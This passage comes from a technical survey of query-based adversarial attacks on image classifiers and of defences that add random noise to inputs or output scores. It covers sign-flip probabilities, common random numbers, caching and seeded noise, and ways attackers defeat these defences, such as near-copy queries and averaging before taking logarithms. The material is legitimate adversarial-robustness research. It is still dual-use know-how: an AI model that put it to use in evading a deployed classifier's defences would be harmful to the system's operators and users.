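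The attacker can also reduce the effect of extra noise by adjusting the probe. If the defender raises $\sigma$ tenfold and the attacker keeps the same probe, the noise in the estimate rises tenfold. If the attacker switches to the best probe for the new $\sigma$, the error bound rises by a factor of only 4.6 for a central difference and 3.2 for a forward difference.

The attacker knows neither $\sigma$ nor the derivative bounds, but rough guesses are often enough to choose a useful probe size. Moré and Wild prove that if the guess for $\sigma/B$ is wrong by a factor of 100, the forward difference's error is at most about ten times what it would be with the best probe. They also tested their method on 116 functions whose values came from approximate solutions of linear equations. On 16 of them, mostly the noisiest, the method couldn't estimate the second derivative reliably. On the other 100,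 probes 100 times smaller or larger than the recommended size generally gave slopes with two fewer correct digits, although in five cases one of these probes did slightly better than the recommended one.

The formula can fail badly if the attacker measures the curvature where the function is nearly flat. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (Shi, Xuan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of $(e^t - 1)^2$ at $t = -8$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the tiny second derivative there leads to a recommended probe of 20.5, which reaches points where the exponential is enormous. The estimated slope is about 3.8 billion, while the true slope is −0.0007. Softmax probabilities are bounded, so they can't produce an error this large, but an attacker who measures curvature where the softmax is nearly flat could still choose a probe that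 is much too large.

### When both queries use the same draw

So far $e_1$ and $e_2$ have been independent. If the classifier uses the same random number $e$ for both queries, it cancels:

$$\frac{\big(f(\mu) + e\big) - \big(f(-\mu) + e\big)}{2\mu} = \frac{f(\mu) - f(-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

This is the noise-free estimate, however large $\sigma$ is, and the attacker can use a tiny probe again.

The noise cancels exactly only if it is added to the same quantity that the attacker subtracts. Noise added to the logits doesn't cancel in a difference of probabilities, because the softmax is nonlinear, but it does cancel in a difference of log-probability ratios. Noise in the margin can also fail to cancel if the runner-up class changes between the two queries, because each class has its own noise.

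Noise added to the input behaves differently. If the defender adds the same random pattern $\eta$ to both inputs, the attacker measures

$$\frac{L(x + \eta + \mu v) - L(x + \eta - \mu v)}{2\mu}$$

where $v$ is the direction of the probe. For small $\mu$ this is the slope at $x + \eta$ instead of at $x$. The estimate is slightly off, but the error no longer grows as the probe shrinks.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) illustrates the independent case with a function of one variable. An attacker queries at 1.000 and 1.001, and the defence adds 0.08 to the first input and −0.03 to the second, so the classifier evaluates the function at 1.080 and 0.971. If the true slope is 1 everywhere, the second answer minus the first is −0.109, and dividing by 0.001 gives an estimated slope of −109. If the defence had added 0.08 to both inputs, the estimate would have been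 exactly 1.

The two-input classifier shows the same contrast on average. Let the input noise have a standard deviation of $\nu = 0.01$ in both $a$ and $b$, and let $\mu = 0.001$. The estimated slope in $a$ then has a standard deviation of about 3.7 with independent draws and about 0.0026 with a shared draw. The shared-draw value is small because the slope of 0.470 changes little over a distance of 0.01.

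The two errors may also be partly related. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, start from the general rule that the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ have correlation $\rho$, the rule gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{central}} = \frac{\sigma^2(1 - \rho)}{2\mu^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{forward}} = \frac{2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)}{\mu^2}$$

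A correlation of 0.99 reduces the standard deviation to a tenth, from 0.707 to 0.0707 in the example with $\sigma = \mu = 0.001$. But for any fixed correlation below 1, the standard deviation still grows without limit as $\mu$ shrinks. A defence that adds some noise per batch and some per query would create a partial correlation, and the subtraction would cancel only the per-batch noise.

### Common random numbers in simulation and optimisation

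Simulation researchers deliberately use shared draws, which they call common random numbers. For example, they can measure how service speed affects waiting times by simulating a queue at two speeds with the same random arrivals. The difference in waiting times then reflects the change in speed, not different arrivals. Jin, Gao and Lam (2026), in *A Min-Max Gradient Search Method for Constrained Simulation Optimization*, reduce the variance of a random-direction gradient estimate by running the simulation at the original and shifted points with the same random numbers.

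Common random numbers also make averaging more efficient. With independent draws, averaging $n$ pairs has the same effect as reducing the noise in a single pair from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The earlier formulas then give a best central probe that shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$ and a root-mean-square error that shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, which agrees with the rates in *An Efficient Finite Difference Approximation via a Double Sample-Recycling Approach* (2024). *On the Convergence Rates of IPA and FDC Derivative Estimators* reports that with common random numbers the error falls as $n^{-1/2}$ under standard conditions, provided the probe shrinks fast enough. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as many pairs with independent draws but only 100 times as many with shared ones.

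Sharing random numbers helps less if a tiny change in the input can make the output jump. Glasserman and Yao stress that for small changes, the benefit depends on continuity, meaning that nearby inputs should give nearby outputs when the random numbers are the same. For example, a defence might turn each pixel black or white depending on a random threshold, and flipping a certain pixel might change the score by $J$. Even with a shared threshold, the pixel's values in the two queries fall on opposite sides of it with probability about $c\mu$, for some constant $c$. The difference between the scores then has variance about $c\mu J^2$, and dividing by $4\mu^2$ gives the variance of the gradient estimate, $cJ^2/(4\mu)$. The error still grows as the probe shrinks, though more slowly than with independent noise.

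Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, show how much a shared draw helps over a whole optimisation. They study how to minimise a convex function that is an average over random draws. The optimiser can't see the average, but for each draw it can get the function's value at two points of its choice, which it uses to take a forward difference along a random direction. Because both values come from the same draw, the estimate's expected squared size stays bounded as $\mu$ approaches zero, so the probe can be arbitrarily small.

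Getting within $\tau$ of the minimum value then takes on the order of $d/\tau^2$ draws, where $d$ is the number of components. If the optimiser can evaluate each draw only once, some functions require on the order of $d^2/\tau^2$ draws. An attacker who faces fresh noise is in this second case even when sending queries in pairs, because each draw affects only one answer. These are worst-case rates for convex functions, so they don't predict query counts for attacks on neural networks. The gap generally disappears for linear functions. This fits the formula for the best probe, since a linear function has no Taylor error, so the attacker can make the probe as large as the domain allows.

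Duchi and colleagues also treat functions with kinks, where the slope jumps. Many neural networks have kinks because their units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Their method shifts both points by the same random amount, so that the pair is unlikely to straddle a kink, and then takes the difference over a much smaller distance. On average, the result is close to the gradient of a blurred version of the function. A defender who adds the same input noise to both queries applies this random shift for the attacker.

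### What the two queries share in practice

People who run a simulation can usually choose the seed, the starting value that determines a generator's random numbers. *Bayesian Optimization Allowing for Common Random Numbers* (2019) describes how reusing a seed at several inputs gives them all the same random numbers. Attackers can't normally set the classifier's seed, so they depend on how the operator programmed it. In *Stochastic Adaptive Optimization with Unreliable Inputs*, Scheinberg and Xie (2025) note that the noise assumption can apply to the difference between two values instead of to each value separately, which is especially useful with common random numbers. An operator can likewise add a lot of noise to every answer and still leave the differences between answers exact.

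The table applies to noise that the operator adds to the output. In the cases where the error cancels, input noise shared by both queries would instead give the slope at a shifted point.

| How the system produces the noise | Error in the difference | Effect of repeating the same query |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise for every query | Survives | Averages the error down |
| One draw per batch | Cancels within a batch, survives between batches | Helps only across batches |
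| Same seed for every query | Cancels | None, and none needed |
| Fresh noise, then cached answers | Survives | None while the answer is stored |
| Seed computed from the input | Survives | None |
| Unintended numerical differences | Survives, usually very small | Reduces only the part that varies |

**Fresh noise and batches.** Byun and colleagues add input noise by drawing a separate random number for every entry of the array of inputs, so two images get different noise even in the same batch. Images in a batch share a draw only if the program makes the random choice once for the whole batch, for example by picking one random image size or one random network. In that case, an attacker can get a shared draw by putting both queries of a pair in the same batch, but on a busy public service they may have no control over which queries are batched together.

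The effect of a fixed seed depends on when the program sets it. If the program resets the seed before every query, all queries get the same noise, and the attacker faces a deterministic classifier with a constant offset in its scores or a constant pattern added to its inputs. If the program sets the seed only once, at the start, successive queries get different random numbers. An experimenter can then reproduce the whole run exactly, but the noise is as independent between queries as it would be without a fixed seed.

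**Cached answers.** A cache stores the answer to each input and returns it whenever that input is repeated, so the attacker cannot average out the noise by repeating a query. The points $x + \mu v$ and $x - \mu v$ are different inputs, so their stored answers contain different noise and the error remains. However, changing one unimportant pixel by 1/255 makes a new input with almost the same true score and fresh noise, so the attacker can average over near-copies.

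A defender can get the same effect without storing anything by computing the seed from the input's digits. The noise is then a fixed but jagged function of the input. Moré and Wild study a similar kind of error. In one test they start with a number near 2, take its square root 30 times and then square the result 31 times. In exact arithmetic this gives the square of the original number, but rounding makes the computed values jump about, with a noise level of about 0.0000005. The same input always gives the same result. The errors aren't independent and don't average to zero, yet the probe size from the random-noise formula came very close to the one with the smallest error.

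An attacker can also get around this defence with near-copies. An NES attacker produces them automatically, because each new random direction gives new inputs, and averaging over the directions reduces the noise. If the defender computes the seed from a coarsely rounded copy of the image, near-copies get the same noise, but the two queries in a pair with a small probe will often round to the same image too, and their noise will cancel.

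**Unintended numerical differences.** Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits of a sum. Even without added noise, parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, or when the batch size changes. If this changes a score by about 0.000001, a central difference with $\mu = 0.0001$ has a standard deviation of about 0.007, which is small beside the example's slope of 0.470. With a lower-precision number format, the errors can be thousands of times larger, which is enough to matter for small probes. Repeating a query averages out the rounding error that changes from run to run, but not the part that is the same every time.

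An attacker can find out which kind of noise they face with a few queries. Sending one input twice shows whether repeats agree. To see whether noise survives between neighbouring inputs, they can compute

$$f(\mu) - 2f(0) + f(-\mu)$$

For a smooth score without noise, the second difference $f(\mu) - 2f(0) + f(-\mu)$ is about $\mu^2 f''(0)$. In the example, with $\mu = 0.001$, its size is about 0.0000002. Shared additive noise cancels here as well, but independent noise contributes a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma$, or 0.0024 for $\sigma = 0.001$, about 10,000 times larger. Moré and Wild estimate the noise level from six to eight function values, far fewer than the 2018 NES attack uses for a single step.

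## How often noise gives the wrong sign

Many of the attacks described so far, such as sign steps and search attacks, use only the sign of a measured difference. An estimate that is five times too large doesn't hurt these attacks if its sign is right. The most important number for them is the sign-flip probability, the chance that the measured difference has the opposite sign to the true one.

### Output noise and a central difference

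Suppose the attacker takes a central difference and the classifier adds independent Gaussian noise to each score. Between the two queries the true score changes by about $2\mu g$, where $g$ is the true slope. The noise contributes $e_1 - e_2$, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The sign comes out wrong if this noise goes against the true change and is larger than it:

$$P_{\text{flip}} = \Phi\left(-\frac{2\mu|g|}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\mu|g|}{\sigma}\right)$$

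Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. Dividing by $2\mu$ magnifies the error in the estimate but can't change the estimate's sign. Small probes cause sign flips because the true change between the queries is small.

For the two-input classifier, with a slope of 0.470 in $a$ and $\sigma = 0.001$, the formula gives:

| Probe size $\mu$ | True change between central queries | Flips, central | Flips, forward |
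|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000094 | 47% | 49% |
| 0.001 | 0.00094 | 25% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.0094 | practically 0 | 0.04% |

A forward difference gives the wrong sign as often as a central difference with half the probe size, because both place their two queries the same distance apart. To keep wrong signs below 5%, the attacker needs a true change between the two queries of at least 2.3$\sigma$, which in this example takes a central probe of about 0.0025.

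Small gradient components flip most. With $\sigma = \mu = 0.001$, the slope of 0.470 flips 25% of the time, the slope of −0.235 in $b$ flips 37% of the time, and slopes of 0.047 and 0.0047 would flip 47% and 49.7% of the time. For small slopes the formula is approximately

$$P_{\text{flip}} \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\mu|g|}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma}$$

so the attacker's advantage over a coin toss shrinks in proportion to the slope.

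Could a defender cause more flips with a different kind of noise? *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018), a paper on training networks with gradient signs, gives a bound for any symmetric noise with a single peak. Let $S$ be the size of the slope divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, which here is $\sqrt{2}\,\mu|g|/\sigma$. Then

$$P_{\text{flip}} \le \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{9S^2} & \text{if } S > \dfrac{2}{\sqrt{3}} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2} - \dfrac{S}{2\sqrt{3}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

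For the three probe sizes in the table, the bound is 48%, 31% and 0.5%. So at $\mu = 0.001$, changing the shape of the noise without changing $\sigma$ can raise the flip probability from 25% to at most 31%. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) replaces the two cases with a single, looser formula, $\frac{1}{2} - S/(2\sqrt{4 + S^2})$, which gives 34% at the same $\mu$.

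### Input noise and a random direction

When the defender adds noise to the input, the errors in the answers depend on the gradient too. Suppose the attacker queries $x$ and $x + \mu u$, where $u$ is a random Gaussian direction, and the defender adds independent Gaussian noise $\nu v_2$ to the first input and $\nu v_1$ to the second. If the margin is close to linear over these distances, the measured difference is

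$$\mu\, g \cdot u + \nu\, g \cdot (v_1 - v_2)$$

where $g$ is now the whole gradient. The first term is the true change, with a standard deviation of $\mu\lVert g \rVert$ over random directions. The second is noise, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\nu\lVert g \rVert$. With two independent standard Gaussian variables $a$ and $b$, the true change is $\lVert g \rVert \mu a$ and the measured one is $\lVert g \rVert(\mu a + \sqrt{2}\,\nu b)$.

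Now plot $(a, b)$ as a point in the plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. The true change is positive to the right of the vertical axis, and the measured change is positive on one side of a line tilted from that axis by an angle $\theta$, where $\tan\theta = \sqrt{2}\,\nu/\mu$. The signs disagree in two opposite wedges of angle $\theta$, which together take up $2\theta$ of the full $2\pi$. Therefore

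$$P_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}{\mu}\right)$$

Javeri and colleagues prove that, along a random Gaussian direction, the slopes given by any two gradients have opposite signs with probability $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients.

| $\nu/\mu$ | Flips, queries at $x$ and $x + \mu u$ | Flips, queries at $x + \mu u$ and $x - \mu u$ |
|---|---|---|
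| 0.1 | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 10 | 48% | 46% |

The length of the gradient cancels out, so input noise flips the same share of signs where the margin is steep as where it is flat. With output noise, $\sigma$ replaces $\nu\lVert g \rVert$ in the formula, and most flips occur where the margin is flat.

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, analyse a defence that adds noise to the output of a hidden layer $h$. Their Theorem 1 holds that the probability of misleading the attacker rises with

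$$\arctan\left(-\left(\frac{2\nu'}{\mu'}\,r^2\right)^{-1/2}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\lVert \nabla_h L \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert}$$

They write $\mu$ and $\nu$ for what appear here as $\mu'$ and $\nu'$. These are variances, so $\mu' = \mu^2$ and $\nu' = \nu^2$. If the defender adds the noise to the input itself, $r = 1$ and the expression becomes $\arctan(-\mu/(\sqrt{2}\,\nu))$. Since $\arctan(-1/t) = \arctan(t) - \pi/2$ for positive $t$, this equals $\pi P_{\text{flip}} - \pi/2$. The two results agree, and the linear model also gives the actual probability for a hidden layer:

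$$P_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,r\,\nu}{\mu}\right)$$

The factor $r$ is the norm of the margin's gradient at the hidden layer, where the defender adds noise, divided by its norm at the input, where the attacker probes. With $\nu = \mu$, the flip probability is 30% at a ratio of 1, 39% at a ratio of 2, and 20% at a ratio of 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues measured the ratio at several layers of a CIFAR-10 network before and after one gradient step towards an adversarial example. It was higher after the step, so an attacker may face more flips as the attack proceeds. They also point out that the arctangent is bounded, so extra noise eventually stops helping the defender.

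Noise at a layer with a large $r$ hinders the attacker but also affects honest users. It shifts the margin by a random amount with standard deviation $s = \nu\lVert \nabla_h L \rVert$, and in the linear model a correctly classified image gets the wrong label with probability $\Phi(-L/s)$. For a single image, the attacker's flips and the honest user's errors both depend only on $s$, so every layer offers the same trade-off. The choice of layer still matters because the defender must use one $\nu$ for all images. Nguyen and colleagues argue for layers where the images with large gradient norms also have large margins, since those images can tolerate the noise.

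### Probing one pixel

Input noise is much harder on an attacker who probes one component at a time. The probe changes the margin through a single slope, but the noise changes it through all of them. If all $d$ slopes have the same size, a central difference in one component flips with probability

$$P_{\text{flip}} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\mu}{\nu\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$ and $\mu = \nu$, noise gives this estimate the wrong sign 49% of the time. At the same $\mu$ and $\nu$, an estimate from a mirrored pair along a random direction has the wrong sign only 20% of the time.

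The comparison favours the random direction because its probe is about $\sqrt{d}$, or 55, times as long. A one-pixel probe of the same length would give the wrong sign only 8% of the time. But that probe is impossible with $\nu = 0.01$, because the attacker would have to move the pixel by 0.55 in both directions, and pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

### An upper bound on flips

Qin and colleagues also analyse flips, for search attacks on a classifier with input noise. Their Theorem 3 gives

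$$P_{\text{flip}} \le \frac{2L_0\,\nu\sqrt{d}}{|h|}$$

where $h$ is the true change in the margin and $L_0$ limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. They conclude that a larger $\nu/\mu$ makes the attacker more likely to go wrong, because it makes the right-hand side larger. But this is an upper bound. The theorem would still hold if the noise never flipped a sign, so it can't show that flips happen or that they become more common.

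The bound on the probability of a wrong sign is loose. Qin and colleagues approximate $|h|$ by $L_0\mu\lVert u \rVert$, and a Gaussian direction has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the bound becomes $2\nu/\mu$. At $\nu = 0.1\mu$ the bound is 20%, while the arctangent formula gives 4.5%. At $\nu = \mu/2$ the linear model gives about 20%, but the bound reaches 1, so it doesn't limit the probability at this or any higher noise level.

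Even this version is too optimistic, because the approximation treats $u$ as if it pointed along the gradient. Most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so $|h|$ is smaller by a factor of around $\sqrt{d}$. For a typical direction on a CIFAR-10 image, the original bound already exceeds 1 when $\nu$ is about 0.6% of $\mu$. Qin and colleagues are still right that flips increase with $\nu/\mu$, at least where the margin is close to linear, and their attack failure rates generally rise with this ratio too. However, the arctangent formula and the experiments support this claim, rather than the theorem.

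### Hidden signs and reversed signs

None of these flip probabilities reaches one half, however strong the noise, and the same holds for other noise distributions. Let the true change be $c > 0$, and let the errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ be independent with the same distribution. The sign flips when $e_1 - e_2$ falls below $-c$. This is as likely as $e_1 - e_2$ falling above $c$, because swapping the errors does not change their joint distribution. There is also a positive probability that the difference falls in between. If we divide the number line into intervals of length $c$, at least one has a positive probability of containing $e_1$, and so a positive probability of containing both errors, which are then at most $c$ apart. The probability of a flip is therefore less than one half.

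In these linear models, independent noise with the same distribution at both points can give the wrong sign, but never makes it more likely than the right one. This matters when the attacker repeats the measurement and takes a majority vote. A vote of nine is wrong about 5% of the time if each measurement is wrong 25% of the time, but about 95% of the time if each is wrong 75% of the time, and more votes make it worse. *signSGD* (2018) compares repeated signs to a repetition code, in which a sender transmits the same bit many times over a noisy line and the receiver takes the majority. This works whenever the error rate is below one half, although it can take many repeats if the rate is close to that.

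An attacker can still find the correct sign by majority vote when the defender's noise is very heavy-tailed. *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise in Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) bounds the vote's error for symmetric, single-peaked noise, even with infinite variance, and the bound goes to zero as the number of votes grows.

The result can fail if the noise changes the average answer by different amounts at the two points. For example, the function $f(t) = -t + 2a\sin(t/a)$ is a falling line with a small ripple, and its slope at zero is +1. If the defender adds input noise with $\nu = 2a$, the noise smooths out most of the ripple, and the average answer has a slope of −0.73 at zero. Averaging more measurements then makes the attacker more confident of a sign that is wrong for the original function. That sign may still be the one the attacker needs. Nguyen and colleagues count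 an attack on a random classifier as successful if the classifier's average output gives the wrong label, and the attacker's measurements estimate the slope of that average.

A defender can also reverse signs on purpose by returning altered scores whose slopes point the wrong way (a later section covers such defences). The angle rule describes both cases. With independent noise, the angle $\theta$ in the arctangent formula never reaches 90°, so the flip rate stays below 50%. Deliberately altered scores can have a gradient at any angle to the true one, up to 180°, where every comparison flips. Javeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on flips for this kind of defence, which is what Qin and colleagues would have needed. If the classifier alters every answer, Javeri's bound is $\theta/\pi$ minus a correction that grows with the probe size and the number of input components, so it guarantees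 little for large probes. Even an angle below 90° can do lasting damage when the distortion is deterministic, because repeating a query returns the same error.

### What flips do to a sign step

*Stochastic Sign Descent Methods* (2019) analyses optimisers that move by the sign of an estimated gradient. It allows the estimates to be biased and to have unbounded variance, but assumes that each component's sign is right with probability above one half. It gives a counterexample in which the method fails to converge without this assumption. Coordinate probing under independent noise meets the assumption wherever the margin is close to linear and the slope isn't zero, so such noise slows a sign attack but doesn't reverse its direction.

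The slowdown is easy to calculate. A component with flip probability $P_i$ moves the right way with probability $1 - P_i$ and the wrong way with probability $P_i$, so a sign step of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin on average by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|\,(1 - 2P_i)$$

In the two-input example with $\sigma = \mu = 0.001$, noise flips the estimated sign with probability 25% for one input and 37% for the other, and the expected fall is 42% of what it would be with exact signs.

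A sign step discards magnitude, so it moves a component whose estimated sign is effectively random as far as one whose sign is nearly certain. Uncertain components usually have small slopes, so moving them the wrong way hardly weakens the attack. Discarding magnitude also limits the effect of extreme errors. With a tiny probe, a step proportional to the noisy estimate would usually be far too long, whereas a sign step never moves a component by more than $\varepsilon$.

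An NES attacker combines many random directions before taking the sign, so a flipped comparison doesn't translate directly into a wrong sign in the finished gradient. Consider again 25 mirrored pairs on a CIFAR-10 image whose slopes all have the same size:

| $\nu/\mu$ | Flipped pairs | Correct signs in the gradient | Fall in margin, compared with exact signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 53.6% | 7.2% |
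| 1 | 20% | 52.9% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 46% | 50.5% | 1.0% |

At $\nu = \mu$, the noise flips a fifth of the pairs but reduces the step's effect by only about a fifth, because the random directions already cause most of the wrong signs. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that NES almost never failed against a CIFAR-10 network when $\nu$ and $\mu$ were both 0.01. At $\nu = 10\mu$, each step has about a seventh of the effect it would have without noise. An attacker whose budget allows about seven times as many small steps could make up the difference, provided the gradient doesn't change much over those steps.

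In the one-step experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the attack still worked on most images with about 40% of the gradient signs wrong. Under output noise, an attacker with enough queries to probe every component would reach that flip rate when the true change between the two queries was only 0.36 times $\sigma$. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found a similar tolerance on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, when only the signs of the largest 30% of slopes were guaranteed to be correct. Output noise causes a similar pattern of errors when an attacker probes coordinates, because it is less likely to flip the signs of large slopes.

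### What flips do to random search

A search attack makes a decision after every comparison. A flip makes the attacker either accept a change that raises the margin or reject one that lowers it. Byun and colleagues argue that input noise makes local search resemble random motion. In the linear model, this depends on $\nu/\mu$. Suppose the attacker proposes random Gaussian changes of size $\mu$ and queries both the current and the changed image each time. The average fall in the margin per proposal, as a fraction of its value without noise, is then

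$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2\nu^2/\mu^2}}$$

The search keeps 99% of its noise-free speed when $\nu/\mu = 0.1$, 58% when the ratio is 1, and 7% when it is 10. At a ratio of 1, nearly a third of the decisions are wrong, but the search still keeps more than half its speed because most of the errors involve changes that would barely have moved the margin. The search comes close to random motion only at much larger ratios.

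SignHunter starts with large changes and moves on to smaller ones, so its flip probability rises during the attack. For a CIFAR-10 image with slopes of equal size, a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and input noise of $\nu = 0.01$, the comparison goes wrong 4.5% of the time when the attacker flips all 3,072 signs of a random starting pattern. This rises to 27% for a block of 48 components and 45% for a single component. The attacker can still make the early decisions fairly reliably, and those matter most.

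The balance between accepting bad changes and rejecting good ones depends on how many proposed changes are good. Late in an attack, most may raise the margin. If only 5% of proposed changes lower it and 30% of all decisions are wrong, about nine in ten accepted changes are bad. The real share should be lower, since very bad changes are easier to recognise.

All these rates assume fresh noise in both answers. The Square attack instead compares each new answer with the lowest margin recorded so far. After 100 queries of images with the same true margin, output noise makes the lowest answer about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average. A change that truly lowers the margin by one standard deviation then has only about a 7% chance of beating the record, so the attacker rejects most such changes. The noise in each new answer is still independent and symmetric, but the attacker kept the stored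 answer because it was low, so its error has a different distribution and the one-half limit doesn't apply.

Querying the current image again before each comparison removes this bias but doubles the number of queries, and it may not help. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) compares the two policies for simple random search, mainly on LeadingOnes, a test problem that scores a bit string by the number of ones at its start. The search did much better when it kept its old evaluations, even when a constant fraction of all evaluations were faulty. A fresh evaluation can make the current solution look worse than it is, and the search then easily accepts something worse. If a stored score is too high, the search on LeadingOnes can usually find a nearby solution that really has that score.

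For an attacker, the second point holds only if the noise is small compared with the progress still available. If a few more good changes can lower the margin by 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, the search can match the best margin it has recorded, which noise made too low. Otherwise the search stalls, and the attacker has to query the current image again or make larger changes.

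## Noise added to the output scores

An operator can corrupt the attacker's gradient estimate by adding a random number to each score before returning it. The classifier runs as usual, so this takes no retraining and no extra forward pass. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) proposed adding independent Gaussian noise to every class probability, and *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) revised and extended that work.

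### How much noise the label survives

Let $\delta$ be the gap between the probabilities of the true class and a rival class. The rival overtakes if the difference between their two noise values exceeds $\delta$. That difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so

$$P_{\text{overtake}} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Both papers divide $\delta$ by the variance, $2\sigma^2$, instead of the standard deviation, $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The published formula therefore underestimates how often the noise produces a wrong label for every $\sigma$ below 0.71, which includes all the noise levels in the experiments below. For example, if the gap is 0.1 and the operator accepts a wrong label 1% of the time, the correct formula gives a maximum $\sigma$ of 0.030. The published formula gives 0.147, at which the rival actually wins 31% of the time.

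Wrong labels also become more common as the number of classes grows. An ImageNet classifier has 999 classes besides the true one, and a large noise value can give any of them the highest score, even one with almost no probability. Suppose the true class has probability 0.5 and the others share the rest equally. With $\sigma = 0.1$, any particular other class scores higher than the true class 0.02% of the time, but at least one of them does so about 5% of the time. With $\sigma = 0.24$, even an image that the classifier assigns to the true class with probability 1 gets a wrong label about 19% of the time.

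Those happen to be the noise levels that stopped an NES-style attack on 100 ImageNet images. Khan and colleagues report the NES results, and Park and colleagues add the bandit attack:

| Noise variance | $\sigma$ | NES success | Bandit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.0576 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Noise at $\sigma = 0.01$ hardly ever changes a label, but NES still had a 73% success rate against it. Noise strong enough to stop NES would give honest users some wrong answers. ZOO was much easier to stop. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a $\sigma$ below 0.001 blocked it without measurable loss of accuracy.

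### The bias from taking logarithms

ZOO's loss is a difference of log-probabilities, $\log p_y - \log p_k$, and the logarithm of a noisy number is too low on average. It curves downwards, so a random drop in $p$ lowers $\log p$ by more than an equal rise increases it. For noise that is small compared with $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\log(p + e)] \approx \log p - \frac{\sigma^2}{2p^2}$$

Khan and colleagues use this expansion to calculate the error in a central difference. To leading order, their result is

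$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{4\mu}\left[\left(\frac{1}{p_k^2} - \frac{1}{p_y^2}\right)_{+\mu} - \left(\frac{1}{p_k^2} - \frac{1}{p_y^2}\right)_{-\mu}\right]$$

where the subscripts mark the two queries. The 2019 paper labels this the expected absolute error, but it is the average error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. The 2021 version corrects the label.

As the probe size $\mu$ shrinks, the bias approaches a constant, because the bracket shrinks in proportion to the $\mu$ in the denominator. For a single term $\log p$, the bias exaggerates the slope by a fraction $\sigma^2/p^2$. The random part of the error grows without limit as $\mu$ shrinks. In the two-input classifier, the log loss has a slope of 2 in $a$. With $\sigma = 0.001$ and ZOO's probe size of 0.0001, the bias is about 0.00001 and the random error has a standard deviation of about 22, so the bias can't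 be why ZOO fails at such noise levels. In this example the bias also has the same sign as the slope, as it always does when the true class gains probability while the runner-up loses it.

The bias matters more to an attacker who averages, because its size depends on whether they average before or after taking the logarithm. Suppose $p = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.002$. If the attacker takes the logarithm of each noisy answer and averages the results, the average settles about 0.02 below the true log-probability, however many queries they make. If they average $M$ answers before taking the logarithm, the noise variance falls to $\sigma^2/M$, and with $M = 100$ the bias is only 0.0002. Aithal and Li (2021), who study the same defence, show that the two methods agree when the noise is small enough. Once $\sigma$ gets close to $p$, the attacker should clearly average first.

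### Scores below zero

When $\sigma$ is larger than $p$, many noisy probabilities are negative. With $p = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, 46% are negative. Their logarithms are undefined, so what the attacker can learn depends on how the operator post-processes the scores.

If the service returns negative scores, the attacker can recover $p$ by averaging all the scores. In their experiments, Aithal and Li replaced negative scores with their absolute values and capped scores at 1. In the example, this raises the average returned score from 0.001 to 0.0080. Worse for the attacker, the slope of the average with respect to $p$ is only $2\Phi(p/\sigma) - 1$, or 0.08, so a small change in the true probability appears at a twelfth of its size even after unlimited averaging. Replacing negative scores with zero shrinks the change less, since the slope is $\Phi(p/\sigma)$, or 0.54. Neither rule reverses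 the direction of the change, but both obscure changes in $p$ more than the noise alone would, especially for classes with small probabilities, such as the target at the start of a targeted attack.

Aithal and Li also preserved the predicted label in their score-based experiments. If the noise displaced the top class, they kept adding positive noise to its score until it was on top again. An operator can therefore avoid the label errors calculated above, but the returned scores will be further from the true ones.

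### Signal, noise and the number of queries

To predict how much such noise costs an attacker, Aithal and Li calculate a signal-to-noise ratio, the square of the true value divided by the variance of the noise. They analyse a targeted NES attack that tries to raise the logarithm of the target class's probability. Write $\Delta p$ for the true change in that probability between the two queries of a pair. If the probabilities at the two points are nearly equal, their formula reduces to

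$$\mathrm{SNR} \approx \frac{(\Delta p)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

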